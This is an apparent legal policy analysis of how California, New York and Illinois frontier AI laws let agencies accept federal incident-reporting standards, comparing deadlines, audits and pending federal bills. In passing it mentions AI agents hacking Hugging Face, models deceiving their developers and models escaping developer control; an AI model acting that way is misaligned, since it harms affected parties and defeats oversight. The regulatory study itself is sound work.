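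The law's purposes give the department a reason to reject some federal definitions. The department must aim for a definition of frontier model that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A federal threshold so high that it missed most of the leading models would not do this. A lower threshold is harder to judge because the legislature, in its findings, favours sparing smaller companies behind the frontier but also warns that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

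California's procedure covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the department has no instruction to follow a federal definition of a reportable incident. The New York and Illinois laws do not require their agencies to align recommended updates with federal definitions.

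Congress has not yet enacted a frontier AI law with a definition for the department to follow. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills pending in Congress on 4 December 2026.

The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department invited comments on all three definitions by 1 June 2026, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports, showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department does not appear to have published its recommendations since then.

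On 18 November, the Governor of California released separate recommendations, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They could affect how much of California's law a federal standard can replace. If the legislature added the proposed wider incident reporting to section 22757.13, the existing clause would cover it. If it put the proposed independent testing and emergency shutdown procedures in another section, a federal standard could replace them only if the legislature also widened the clause.

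## Deciding whether a federal standard qualifies

None of the three laws defines "substantially equivalent", so a state agency official deciding whether to designate a federal rule on AI incidents must use a good deal of judgement.

### The conditions

All three laws allow the agency to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and they share two conditions:

- **Reporting.** The document must impose or state requirements for critical safety incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own.
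- **Purpose.** The document must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

Illinois adds two more:

- **Method.** The document must pursue that purpose "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act".
- **Audits.** The document must require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments and their incident reporting, under requirements substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter.

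A document that misses any of a state's conditions does not qualify in that state. All three laws expressly allow a federal standard to qualify even if it does not require reports to the state. This fits one reason the California Legislature gave for incident reporting, which is to keep "public authorities" informed so that "the government" can respond. A report to a federal agency serves that aim, at least if the agency acts on it.

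The purpose condition is easy to meet in California and New York because it depends on the federal document's purpose, not its effectiveness. But it probably excludes general rules on data breaches or network security. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a rule written without AI in mind is unlikely to have been intended to reduce it.

Voluntary guidance can meet the reporting condition, since a document may "impose" requirements or just "state" them. The Illinois audit condition is harder for guidance to meet. The document must "require" the audits, and voluntary guidance does not require anything in the ordinary sense. A California official could therefore designate a voluntary federal reporting standard that an Illinois official would have to reject.

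The reporting and audit conditions accept a federal standard that is "stricter than" the Illinois act, but the method condition accepts only one that is substantially equivalent. Illinois manages catastrophic risk mainly through published frameworks, transparency reports and audits. A federal licensing scheme, under which no company could release a frontier model without the government's approval, might reduce the risk much more, but by a different method. A literal reading of the condition would exclude it. An official who wanted to designate the scheme could argue that it is at least equivalent because a licence application contains everything a framework does. Wilson Sonsini read the condition as requiring the federal standard to match the act's duties on risk assessment, and a demanding licensing scheme would probably pass on that reading.

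For the audit condition, the official has to compare the federal audit with the one section 10 of the act requires. The Illinois General Assembly text requires an independent auditor who is competent in frontier model safety and has access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. A federal audit that relied only on the developer's published documents would fall well short of these requirements.

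The federal audit must cover incident reporting, which the state audit does not, so the official has nothing in the act to compare that one part with. It makes sense to apply the act's general rules on auditors to the whole federal audit.

Illinois therefore offers the widest relief but is the hardest state to satisfy. A federal rule that matched its incident-reporting duty exactly but required no audits would give developers no relief there, even from incident reporting. This audit condition is hard on smaller frontier developers, which Illinois doesn't require to be audited but which can't use a federal reporting rule unless it requires audits of their larger competitors. The condition applies as soon as the clause takes effect, a year before the state's own audit duty begins.

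### Combining federal documents

One federal agency might issue a reporting rule and another an audit standard. Neither document would meet the Illinois conditions alone, so the official would have to decide whether they could qualify together.

The wording suggests that every designated document must meet every condition. The agency must designate "one or more" documents "that meet all of the following conditions", and each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular.

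But several federal documents could arguably qualify together under the Illinois law. The state's Statute on Statutes, which sets general rules for reading Illinois legislation, says that singular words may extend to several things. A regulation and the guidance that explains how to follow it also form one standard, and it would be strange to reject them just because the federal agency published them separately.

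Unrelated documents are a bigger problem because a developer declares its intent to comply with "a" designated document. If Illinois had designated the reporting rule and the audit standard separately, a company might declare for the reporting rule alone and claim relief without undergoing an audit. The agency could prevent this by designating the documents as a single package and accepting only declarations that cover all of it, since the act puts the agency in charge of the declaration process. A court might accept such a package, but a challenger would have the better argument under the act's text unless the documents refer to one another.

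The question hardly arises in California and New York, where any decent federal rule on frontier AI incidents would meet both conditions by itself.

### Comparing a federal rule with the state duty

The reporting condition matters in all three states, and an official can break it into five parts: the deadline, the event that starts the reporting period, the incidents covered, the developers covered and the contents of the report.

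The deadline is the easiest part to compare. Almost any serious federal deadline would be as strict as California's 15 days, but the 72 hours in New York and Illinois are much harder to match. The official should also check that the federal rule requires an emergency alert as fast as the states' 24-hour alert. If it doesn't, a developer that follows the federal rule may be exempt from the state's 24-hour duty without having any similar duty in its place.

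Two rules with the same time limit can set due dates days apart if they start counting at different moments. Suppose a company's engineers find logs on Monday morning that make an incident reasonably likely, and an internal investigation confirms it on Friday morning. Illinois counts 72 hours from the discovery of the logs, so the report is due on Thursday morning. A federal rule that counted 72 hours from confirmation would make it due the following Monday. The delay would also grow with the length of the investigation, which the company controls. The difference matters less for California's official, because such a rule would set a later deadline than California's only if the company took more than 12 days to confirm what it had discovered.

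New York is less clear because the New York State Senate text counts the 72 hours from either a determination or a reasonable belief, and a federal agency could point out that a rule based on determination matches one of these triggers. New York's official should probably still treat the earlier event as the benchmark and reject a rule that waits for confirmation. A company will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it makes a determination, so the reasonable-belief trigger would have almost no effect if companies could wait for a determination.

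The most important consideration is which incidents the federal rule covers, because not requiring a report is worse than allowing a late one. The rule should cover all four kinds of critical safety incident, though it need not use the same words. It would be stricter than the states' laws if it covered every theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and weaker if it covered loss of control only when more than ten people died, since the states' laws cover loss of control that causes even one injury.

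The official should worry more about a federal rule that covers only some of a developer's frontier models, like the earlier example with a threshold of 10^27 operations, than about one that covers fewer developers. If a federal rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, smaller developers would stay under the state's rule, and the state would lose nothing.

The states require little information in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Their reporting systems also record whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. A federal form could easily omit this last item, and that alone should not disqualify an otherwise sound rule. Later updates are optional under all three laws, so a federal rule that required them would be stricter.

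It is less clear whether a federal rule qualifies if it is stricter on one of these points and weaker on another. For example, a federal rule might have a five-day deadline but also cover near misses and thefts of weights that hurt nobody. Over a year it would probably give the authorities much more information than New York's law does, but information about each serious incident could arrive two days later. The word "substantially" leaves room for an overall judgement, and nothing in the text forbids one. But New York's legislature knew about California's 15-day deadline and chose 72 hours, which suggests that it cared about speed in particular. An official would be safer asking whether the federal rule is adequate on each point, and using "substantially" to excuse small differences.

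### Three invented rules

The three rules below are invented. Each applies to all frontier developers and frontier models and has the stated aim of reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident within a set time after they reasonably believe it has occurred, include the same information the states require, and send an alert within 24 hours in an emergency.

| Invented rule | California | New York | Illinois |
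|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: report all four incident types within 72 hours; no audits | Likely qualifies | Likely qualifies | Fails |
| Rule B: the same, but within seven days; no audits | Likely qualifies | Likely fails | Fails |
| Rule C: report cyberattacks only, within 72 hours; no audits | Likely fails | Likely fails | Fails |

Rule A is stricter than California's law and practically identical to New York's. It does not qualify in Illinois because it has no audits. Adding audits would not be enough, because Illinois also requires the rule to manage catastrophic risk in ways equivalent to the act, and Rule A deals only with incidents after they happen. It would also need something like a published framework.

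Rule B still allows less than half of California's 15 days. In New York, it would give a company four more days to report than state law does. That more than doubles the time allowed, so it is difficult to call the two deadlines substantially equivalent. New York's official could reply that four days would matter in few incidents, particularly as the 24-hour alert covers emergencies. That argument is reasonable as policy, but accepting it would mean deciding that the legislature set the wrong deadline. In Illinois, Rule B would fail on the deadline as well as the audits.

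Rule C would cover a model that carried out a catastrophic cyberattack. It would not cover a model that helped somebody release a biological weapon, injured people after its developer lost control of it, or deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The law does not provide for California's official to designate Rule C for cyberattacks alone and keep the state's rule for everything else, because the official has to compare the federal document with the reporting duty as a whole. Designating Rule C outright would be worse, because a company could follow it perfectly, report only cyberattacks, and argue that California had to treat its whole reporting duty as met.

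### How derivatives regulators judged equivalence

Financial regulators have made similar decisions for over a decade. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most of the market in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. Foreign banks that traded swaps with Americans then faced both American rules and those of their home countries. Under a policy called substituted compliance, the CFTC lets such a bank meet an American requirement by following a home-country rule that the CFTC has found comparable to the American one and as comprehensive.

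The CFTC made its first decisions about five months after issuing its final guidance in July 2013. On 20 December, it approved findings for Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It had reason to hurry because a temporary exemption for foreign firms was about to expire. Later decisions took far longer. In 2021 the CFTC received applications concerning capital and financial reporting rules in Japan, Mexico, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and it decided them in June 2024.

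In 2013 the CFTC accepted only some foreign rules in place of its own. It recognised many rules that apply to a firm as a whole, such as those on risk management, for all six jurisdictions. It recognised some rules for individual trades, but only for the European Union and Japan. Complying with foreign law did not excuse firms from sending the CFTC an annual compliance report. The CFTC made no finding on the reporting of trades to central databases, but its staff gave firms temporary relief.

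State officials can learn from two features of this history. First, the CFTC judged one category of rules at a time, so a weakness in one category did not disqualify the others. California and New York get a similar result by limiting the clause to incident reporting, whereas Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it passes in every area. Second, the CFTC continued to require the reports it needed for its own supervision. The state laws are more lenient because they let a federal report replace the state's. New York comes closest to the CFTC's approach because it requires copies, just as the CFTC's 2024 decisions required firms to send it copies of financial reports they had filed in their home countries.

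The CFTC's experience is only a rough guide, because the agency was comparing long, established rulebooks, while a state official will be comparing a few paragraphs on incident reporting. Comparing those might take only days, and most of the delay would come from the procedure around it.

### Making and ending a designation

In California and New York, the agency "may" designate a federal standard, so an official who finds that a standard qualifies can still decline to designate it. Any designation must be made by regulation. Morrison Foerster described the officials' discretion as broad, and the law firm Davis Polk described approving federal alternatives as the New York office's job. Neither law gives developers a right to apply for a designation or sets a deadline for a decision. In California, a developer could use the general right to petition a state agency for a new regulation. The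 agency must normally respond within 30 days, but it can deny the petition.

Adopting a regulation takes months. California's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least 45 days for public comment, followed by a review of up to 30 working days at the Office of Administrative Law. New York normally allows 60 days for comment, but its Department of Financial Services often takes much longer than the minimum. Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute* (2026) describes one example, a law on short-term consumer credit that the state enacted in May 2025. The department asked for information in July 2025, circulated a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed a rule on 15 July 2026, some 14 months after enactment. That rule covers licences, capital, fees and privacy, so designating one federal document should be considerably faster.

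New York's office can also adopt any regulations it needs to implement the RAISE Act, and can consider requiring additional information after a critical safety incident. SB 53 does not expressly give California's office this power. New York's office could use it to explain in advance how it will judge equivalence, which would help federal agencies that wanted to write a rule New York could accept. It could also require follow-up reports, but a designated federal standard would probably not replace them because they would be required under a different section from the 72-hour reporting duty.

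In Illinois, by contrast, the agency "shall" designate on its website both a declaration process and one or more qualifying federal documents, in consultation with the Attorney General. The agency therefore cannot refuse to designate a document that plainly qualifies just because it would rather receive its own reports, and in this respect developers are better off than in the other two states.

The command to designate is hard to apply when no federal document qualifies. The agency can designate only documents that meet the conditions, and it cannot create a federal standard itself. The best reading is that the duty to designate begins when a qualifying document exists, and that until then the agency should publish the declaration process and say that no document yet qualifies. The act sets no deadline for designating and no penalty for failing to. Illinois courts often treat a procedural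 command to officials as "directory" when the statute attaches no consequence to violating it, meaning that a violation does not invalidate what the officials do. A developer could sue to force a designation, but it would have to name a federal document that met every condition.

Designating a standard on a website should be faster than making a regulation, and the drafters seem to have wanted this, since they replaced the words "by rule" in May 2026. It may also lead to a lawsuit, because the Illinois Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule broadly enough to include many general statements of policy. An opponent of a designation could therefore argue that the agency should have gone through formal rulemaking, though the specific instruction to use the website is a good counterargument.

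A standard that qualifies can later stop qualifying if a federal agency weakens it or a state strengthens its own law. For example, if California cut its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, Rule B would stop qualifying even though Rule B itself had not changed. When a standard stops qualifying, California and New York must revoke its designation. This requires changing a regulation, which could take months. Until the state finishes, a developer that meets the federal standard still counts as compliant, even if the standard has been weakened.

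The Illinois law does not mention revoking a designation. It directs the agency to "issue updated guidance documents on its website" if the conditions are no longer met, and the update would presumably remove the federal standard from the list. But under section 17, a developer's deemed compliance lasts until the developer revokes its declaration, and the section lacks the other two laws' provision that the agency can end it. A company that had relied on the standard could argue that it was still protected. The better view is that the protection applies only while the document is "designated", so removing it from the list is enough to end the protection. The legislature could settle the question by adding California's provision on ending deemed compliance.

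### Limits on adopting future federal rules

State constitutions make it risky for a legislature to avoid these delays by declaring that any future federal rule on AI incidents will count as state law. They give lawmaking power to the state's own legislature and limit how far it can delegate that power. Legislators can read an existing federal text before adopting it, but if they adopt whatever a federal agency may later write, the agency is in effect writing state law.

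In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), the California Supreme Court said that courts generally treated attempts to adopt another jurisdiction's future regulations as an unlawful delegation. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), New York's highest court struck down a state law that gave force to industry codes approved under the federal National Industrial Recovery Act once those codes were filed with the state.

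California's courts later became more flexible. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a proposal in the city of Alhambra to tie firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid, even though future pay there was unknown. The court reasoned that a legislative body may rely on somebody else's later decisions if it settles the basic policy itself and there is some safeguard against abuse. Here, the safeguard was that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay firefighters.

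That safeguard would be missing if California automatically accepted future federal rules on AI. A federal government that wanted lighter regulation would have no reason to protect California's reporting deadline. The interoperability clause provides its own safeguard by having a state agency compare the federal text with the state's requirements before the federal standard counts. The legislature has chosen the policy and set the conditions for applying it, and no developer has to use the federal standard. This is an ordinary delegation to a state agency, and a challenge to it would probably fail. Illinois has a similar test for delegations. In *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), its supreme court asked whether a statute identified the people and activities an agency could regulate, the harm to prevent and the means available. Section 17 and the rest of the act appear to identify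 all of these.

The constitutions of Illinois and New York show that the worry about future federal law persists. Both expressly permit the legislature to define taxable income by reference to federal tax law, including later changes to it. Their drafters must have thought this permission necessary, or at least wanted to remove doubt. Neither constitution has a similar provision for AI.

A law that ends when Congress acts, as the failed Illinois bill SB 3444 would have, is easier to defend than one that adopts federal text. Courts generally let a legislature make its own law depend on a future event.

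A smaller version of the delegation problem arises when a federal agency amends a standard that a state has already designated. Suppose California designated Rule A and the federal agency then extended the rule's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 20 days. If the designation covered the rule "as amended", the agency alone would have loosened California's law until the state revoked the designation, and a company could comply by reporting on day 18. If the designation covered only the version from a particular date, a company that reported on day 18 would comply with federal law but break state law, because it had missed the 72-hour deadline in the designated version.

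Designating a specific dated version of a federal standard is therefore safer for the state on both constitutional and practical grounds. California's rules on regulations already generally require an agency that incorporates an outside document to identify it by date. Illinois has a comparable requirement for formal rules, which excludes later amendments, though it is doubtful whether it applies to a list on a website. Developers would have to keep track of an old version of a federal rule, but the agency can reduce that burden by reviewing each federal amendment promptly and designating the new version if it still qualifies.

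### What the agencies have done so far

As of early December 2026, none of the three agencies appears to have designated a federal standard, proposed a rule for doing so or published a declaration process.

California has had the longest to act. In May 2026, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) linked to a portal for incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The page did not mention federal standards or how a developer could declare its intent to follow one. The office does not need a procedure yet because no standard has been designated.

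New York has spent the autumn setting up its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire in September. The office opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration is due by 1 January 2027, so it is not surprising that designating a federal standard has had to wait.

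If all three states designated the same federal standard, only New York would be sure of receiving copies of the incident reports companies file under it. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and these would omit any reported only to the federal government. The RAISE Act lets New York's office share incident reports with other governmental bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed doing this securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. If New York chose to share the reports, California and Illinois could designate a federal standard and still learn of the incidents reported under it.

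Illinois's duty to publish a declaration process begins on 1 January 2027.

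## Checking current and proposed federal rules against the conditions

No federal rule in force in early December 2026 would qualify in any of the three states. The closest match is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, but it would probably override most of the state duties that developers could otherwise have met by complying with it.

### Current federal rules and guidance

| Federal text | Latest reported position | California | New York | Illinois |
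|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident reporting rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 act on critical infrastructure | Awaiting White House review, November 2026 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Voluntary guidance on AI risk from NIST, the federal standards institute | Published | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| CAISI's agreements with companies to test their models | In use | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2026 executive order on frontier models | Signed by early June 2026 | Likely fails | Likely fails | Likely fails |
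| Reporting standard for AI models at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | No action by July 2026 | No text to judge | No text to judge | No text to judge |

#### The cyber incident rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has a deadline as strict as New York's. A covered company must report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

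These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the rule is late. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed the delays partly to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November.

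The CIRCIA rule will not qualify even when it takes effect, because it deals with attacks on computer systems. If somebody stole a model's weights, the developer would probably have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt, which is more than the states require. But a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or deceives its developer does not normally cause a cyber incident. The CIRCIA rule closely resembles Rule C, the hypothetical rule that covers only cyberattacks.

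The duty also falls on the company that suffers the incident, whereas the state laws put it on the model's developer. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a rule like this would most obviously have required Hugging Face to report, if it covered the company at all.

CIRCIA fails the purpose condition too. Congress passed it in response to attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, not to reduce the risks of frontier models. It also lacks the kind of audits Illinois requires.

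It is not yet clear how many AI developers the rule will cover. CISA's 2024 proposal covered companies above small-business size in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have covered the largest developers. Paubox noted that by October the deadlines were fixed but the scope was still undecided.

CIRCIA has its own interoperability clause. A company need not report an incident to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. This exception applies only if CISA has an agreement with the other agency and a way to get the reports. CISA therefore still learns of the incident, but the California and Illinois clauses do not guarantee that those states will.

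The exception covers only reports to federal agencies, so a report to California would not satisfy CISA. But if Congress created a federal office for AI incidents, one report to it about stolen weights could in principle satisfy both CISA and any state that had designated the office's rule. The White House says it wants less duplicate reporting. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

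#### NIST, the executive order and the FCC

NIST, which houses CAISI, has published voluntary guidance on AI risk. Its 2024 profile on generative AI discusses chemical and biological weapons and advises organisations to report incidents. But the profile lets organisations set their own reporting criteria and sets no deadline, so an official could not call it equivalent even to California's 15-day reporting deadline.

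CAISI's testing agreements do not meet the conditions because they are not laws, regulations or guidance documents. Even if they were, they would fail because testing a model before release is no substitute for reporting accidents to the government afterwards.

The executive order has a similar problem. President Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days before 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the resulting regime for frontier models as voluntary. Even a thorough federal review of a model does not substitute for incident reporting.

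The order also leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model into the regime. A state official therefore couldn't tell from the order whether it covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If an agency later published reporting guidance under the order, the state could assess that guidance separately.

The FCC could produce a stronger candidate. A December 2025 executive order directed it to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace state laws. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that FCC action "remains to be seen".

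An FCC standard adopted as a regulation would be the right type of document, so whether it qualified would depend on its contents. A yearly disclosure form would fail in all three states, while a regulation like the hypothetical Rule A could qualify in California and New York. But an agency trying to displace the state laws has little reason to match their requirements.

### What a voluntary federal text could do

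The three clauses accept guidance documents, so a qualifying standard does not need an act of Congress or a binding regulation. CAISI could publish a few pages asking frontier developers to report the four types of incident to it within 72 hours, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours in an emergency. California and New York could designate that document, though it would still fail Illinois's audit condition. Federal agencies can generally issue non-binding guidance without the public comment period that a regulation requires, so guidance is probably the fastest way to get a usable federal standard.

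The guidance would be voluntary under federal law but binding under state law for any developer that declared its intent to follow it. If that developer reported an incident six days after the guidance's deadline, CAISI could do nothing, but California's attorney general could sue.

Guidance often contains phrases such as "where feasible" or "should consider", which make compliance hard to judge once a state treats the text as a standard. If CAISI asked for reports "as soon as practicable, ideally within 72 hours", a company that reported on the tenth day could argue that it had complied. A state official should therefore ask what a developer would have to do to violate the standard. If the answer is unclear, the document does not state a requirement equivalent to the state's.

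An agency can also withdraw guidance as quickly as it issued it. A new administration might take the document off CAISI's website and stop accepting reports. Until California and New York revoked their designations, companies could be following the standard by sending reports to an office that no longer read them. Before designating any guidance, a state should get the federal agency to commit in writing to keep accepting reports for some period, or at least to give notice before it stops.

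### Proposals in Congress

Of the four congressional proposals for frontier AI below, only one has a public text that comes close to meeting the states' conditions.

| Proposal | Incident reporting | Outside checks | Effect on state laws | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | All frontier developers, within 72 hours | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | California and New York: yes. Illinois: probably |
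| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No reporting deadline | Testing programme at the Department of Energy | Leaves them in place | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unknown | Still in dispute in September | Overrides state AI laws | No text to judge |
| Anthropic's draft | No developer duty in press accounts | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | Overrides some state laws | Probably not |

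Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Digital Policy Alert's entry under the bill's full name, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), dates the bill's introduction to 23 July 2026.

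Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the state laws. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

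The bill's list of reportable incidents is broader than the states'. It includes any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face hack, which fell outside SB 53, would probably have been reportable under the bill if the model involved was above the computing threshold.

On these terms, the bill should qualify easily in California and New York. Its reporting deadline is as short as New York's and starts at the same point, and it covers all frontier developers. The states would also lose less information than the clause normally allows, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports.

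Illinois needs a closer look. The bill requires published frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so its method of managing catastrophic risk is very similar to the Illinois act's. It also requires yearly audits by an independent third party, with access to unredacted documents and a fee that does not depend on the result. Two differences could still cause difficulty:

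- **Who is audited.** Illinois audits frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in a year. The bill audits those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that had spent $600 million on AI would escape the federal audit.
- **What the auditor checks.** Illinois wants a federal audit to cover incident reporting. The bill's audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to incidents but need not mention reporting deadlines.

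Neither gap seems likely to prevent designation. Few companies are likely to train a frontier model while spending so little, and reporting an incident is a natural part of responding to one. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, so that official could close the second gap by requiring frameworks to cover reporting. A strict Illinois official could reasonably wait for those regulations before designating the federal law.

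The bill would require much more of the biggest companies than the state laws do. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

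However, the bill might not remain equivalent to the state laws, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The threshold would need to fall if developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing, as Kaplan's December disclosure suggests they have. If California lowered its own threshold to 10^25, the federal law would no longer cover every model that California's did, and an earlier designation would be hard to defend.

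#### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the state laws

Section 9 of the bill says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas make up most of the three state laws. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The state whistleblower protections might survive because they do not clearly belong to any of the three areas.

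The word "new" makes the section ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, in which case the section would not affect the existing statutes. It could also mean obligations that go beyond what federal law requires, or any obligation specific to AI developers. The sponsors intended the section to reach the existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the section "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. But the summary is not part of the bill, and a court would start with the text.

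How useful the interoperability clause is depends heavily on this word. If the state reporting duties survived, the FRONTIER Act would be the first federal standard worth designating, and the clause would spare developers from reporting twice. If they did not, California would have no reporting duty for a federal standard to replace, so designation would achieve nothing.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The same timing problem affects incident reporting. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving reports, and developers' framework and audit duties would not begin for a year. For up to six months, a developer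 whose model weights had been stolen might have no enforceable duty to report the theft to any government, unless the theft created an imminent danger to life. Congress could fix this by delaying section 9 until the federal reporting system opened.

ARI also objected that the override has no end date and that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have limited its block on state laws about AI model development to three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. But according to a question-and-answer document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the draft covered many more laws, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

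The sponsors therefore narrowed the override but made it permanent. The change satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft and now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But it is worse for the three frontier laws, because they are exactly what the narrower override covers, and it would never expire.

In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that overriding the states with a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork is small now because the three laws are so alike, but it could grow if California adopts its governor's November recommendations. Even without section 9, the bill could reduce duplicate reporting if the three states designated it, although developers would still need separate frameworks and transparency reports for California and New York.

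The House has referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately on AI (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). With less than a month of this Congress left, the bill looks unlikely to pass in its present form.

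#### Proposals in the Senate

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. This testing could reveal dangers that no published framework would. But the bill sets no deadline for developers to report incidents, so it would fail the reporting condition in all three states.

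A Senate Republican framework from March 2026 included a similar programme, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. At the same time, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

A third Senate effort has more powerful backers. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described these terms in September, when the negotiators had not published any text.

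If the eventual bill contains no incident reporting, it will not meet any of the three states' conditions, however strict it is about releases. Even with incident reporting, it could fall short in Illinois. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models, but a government test of a model is not an independent audit of a company's risk assessments. Because the bill relies on a power to block releases, it could also fail the method condition if that condition is read literally, as could a licensing scheme.

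#### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that Politico found the bill's language similar to SB 53's. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. SB 53 covers more risks, including those from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

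Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

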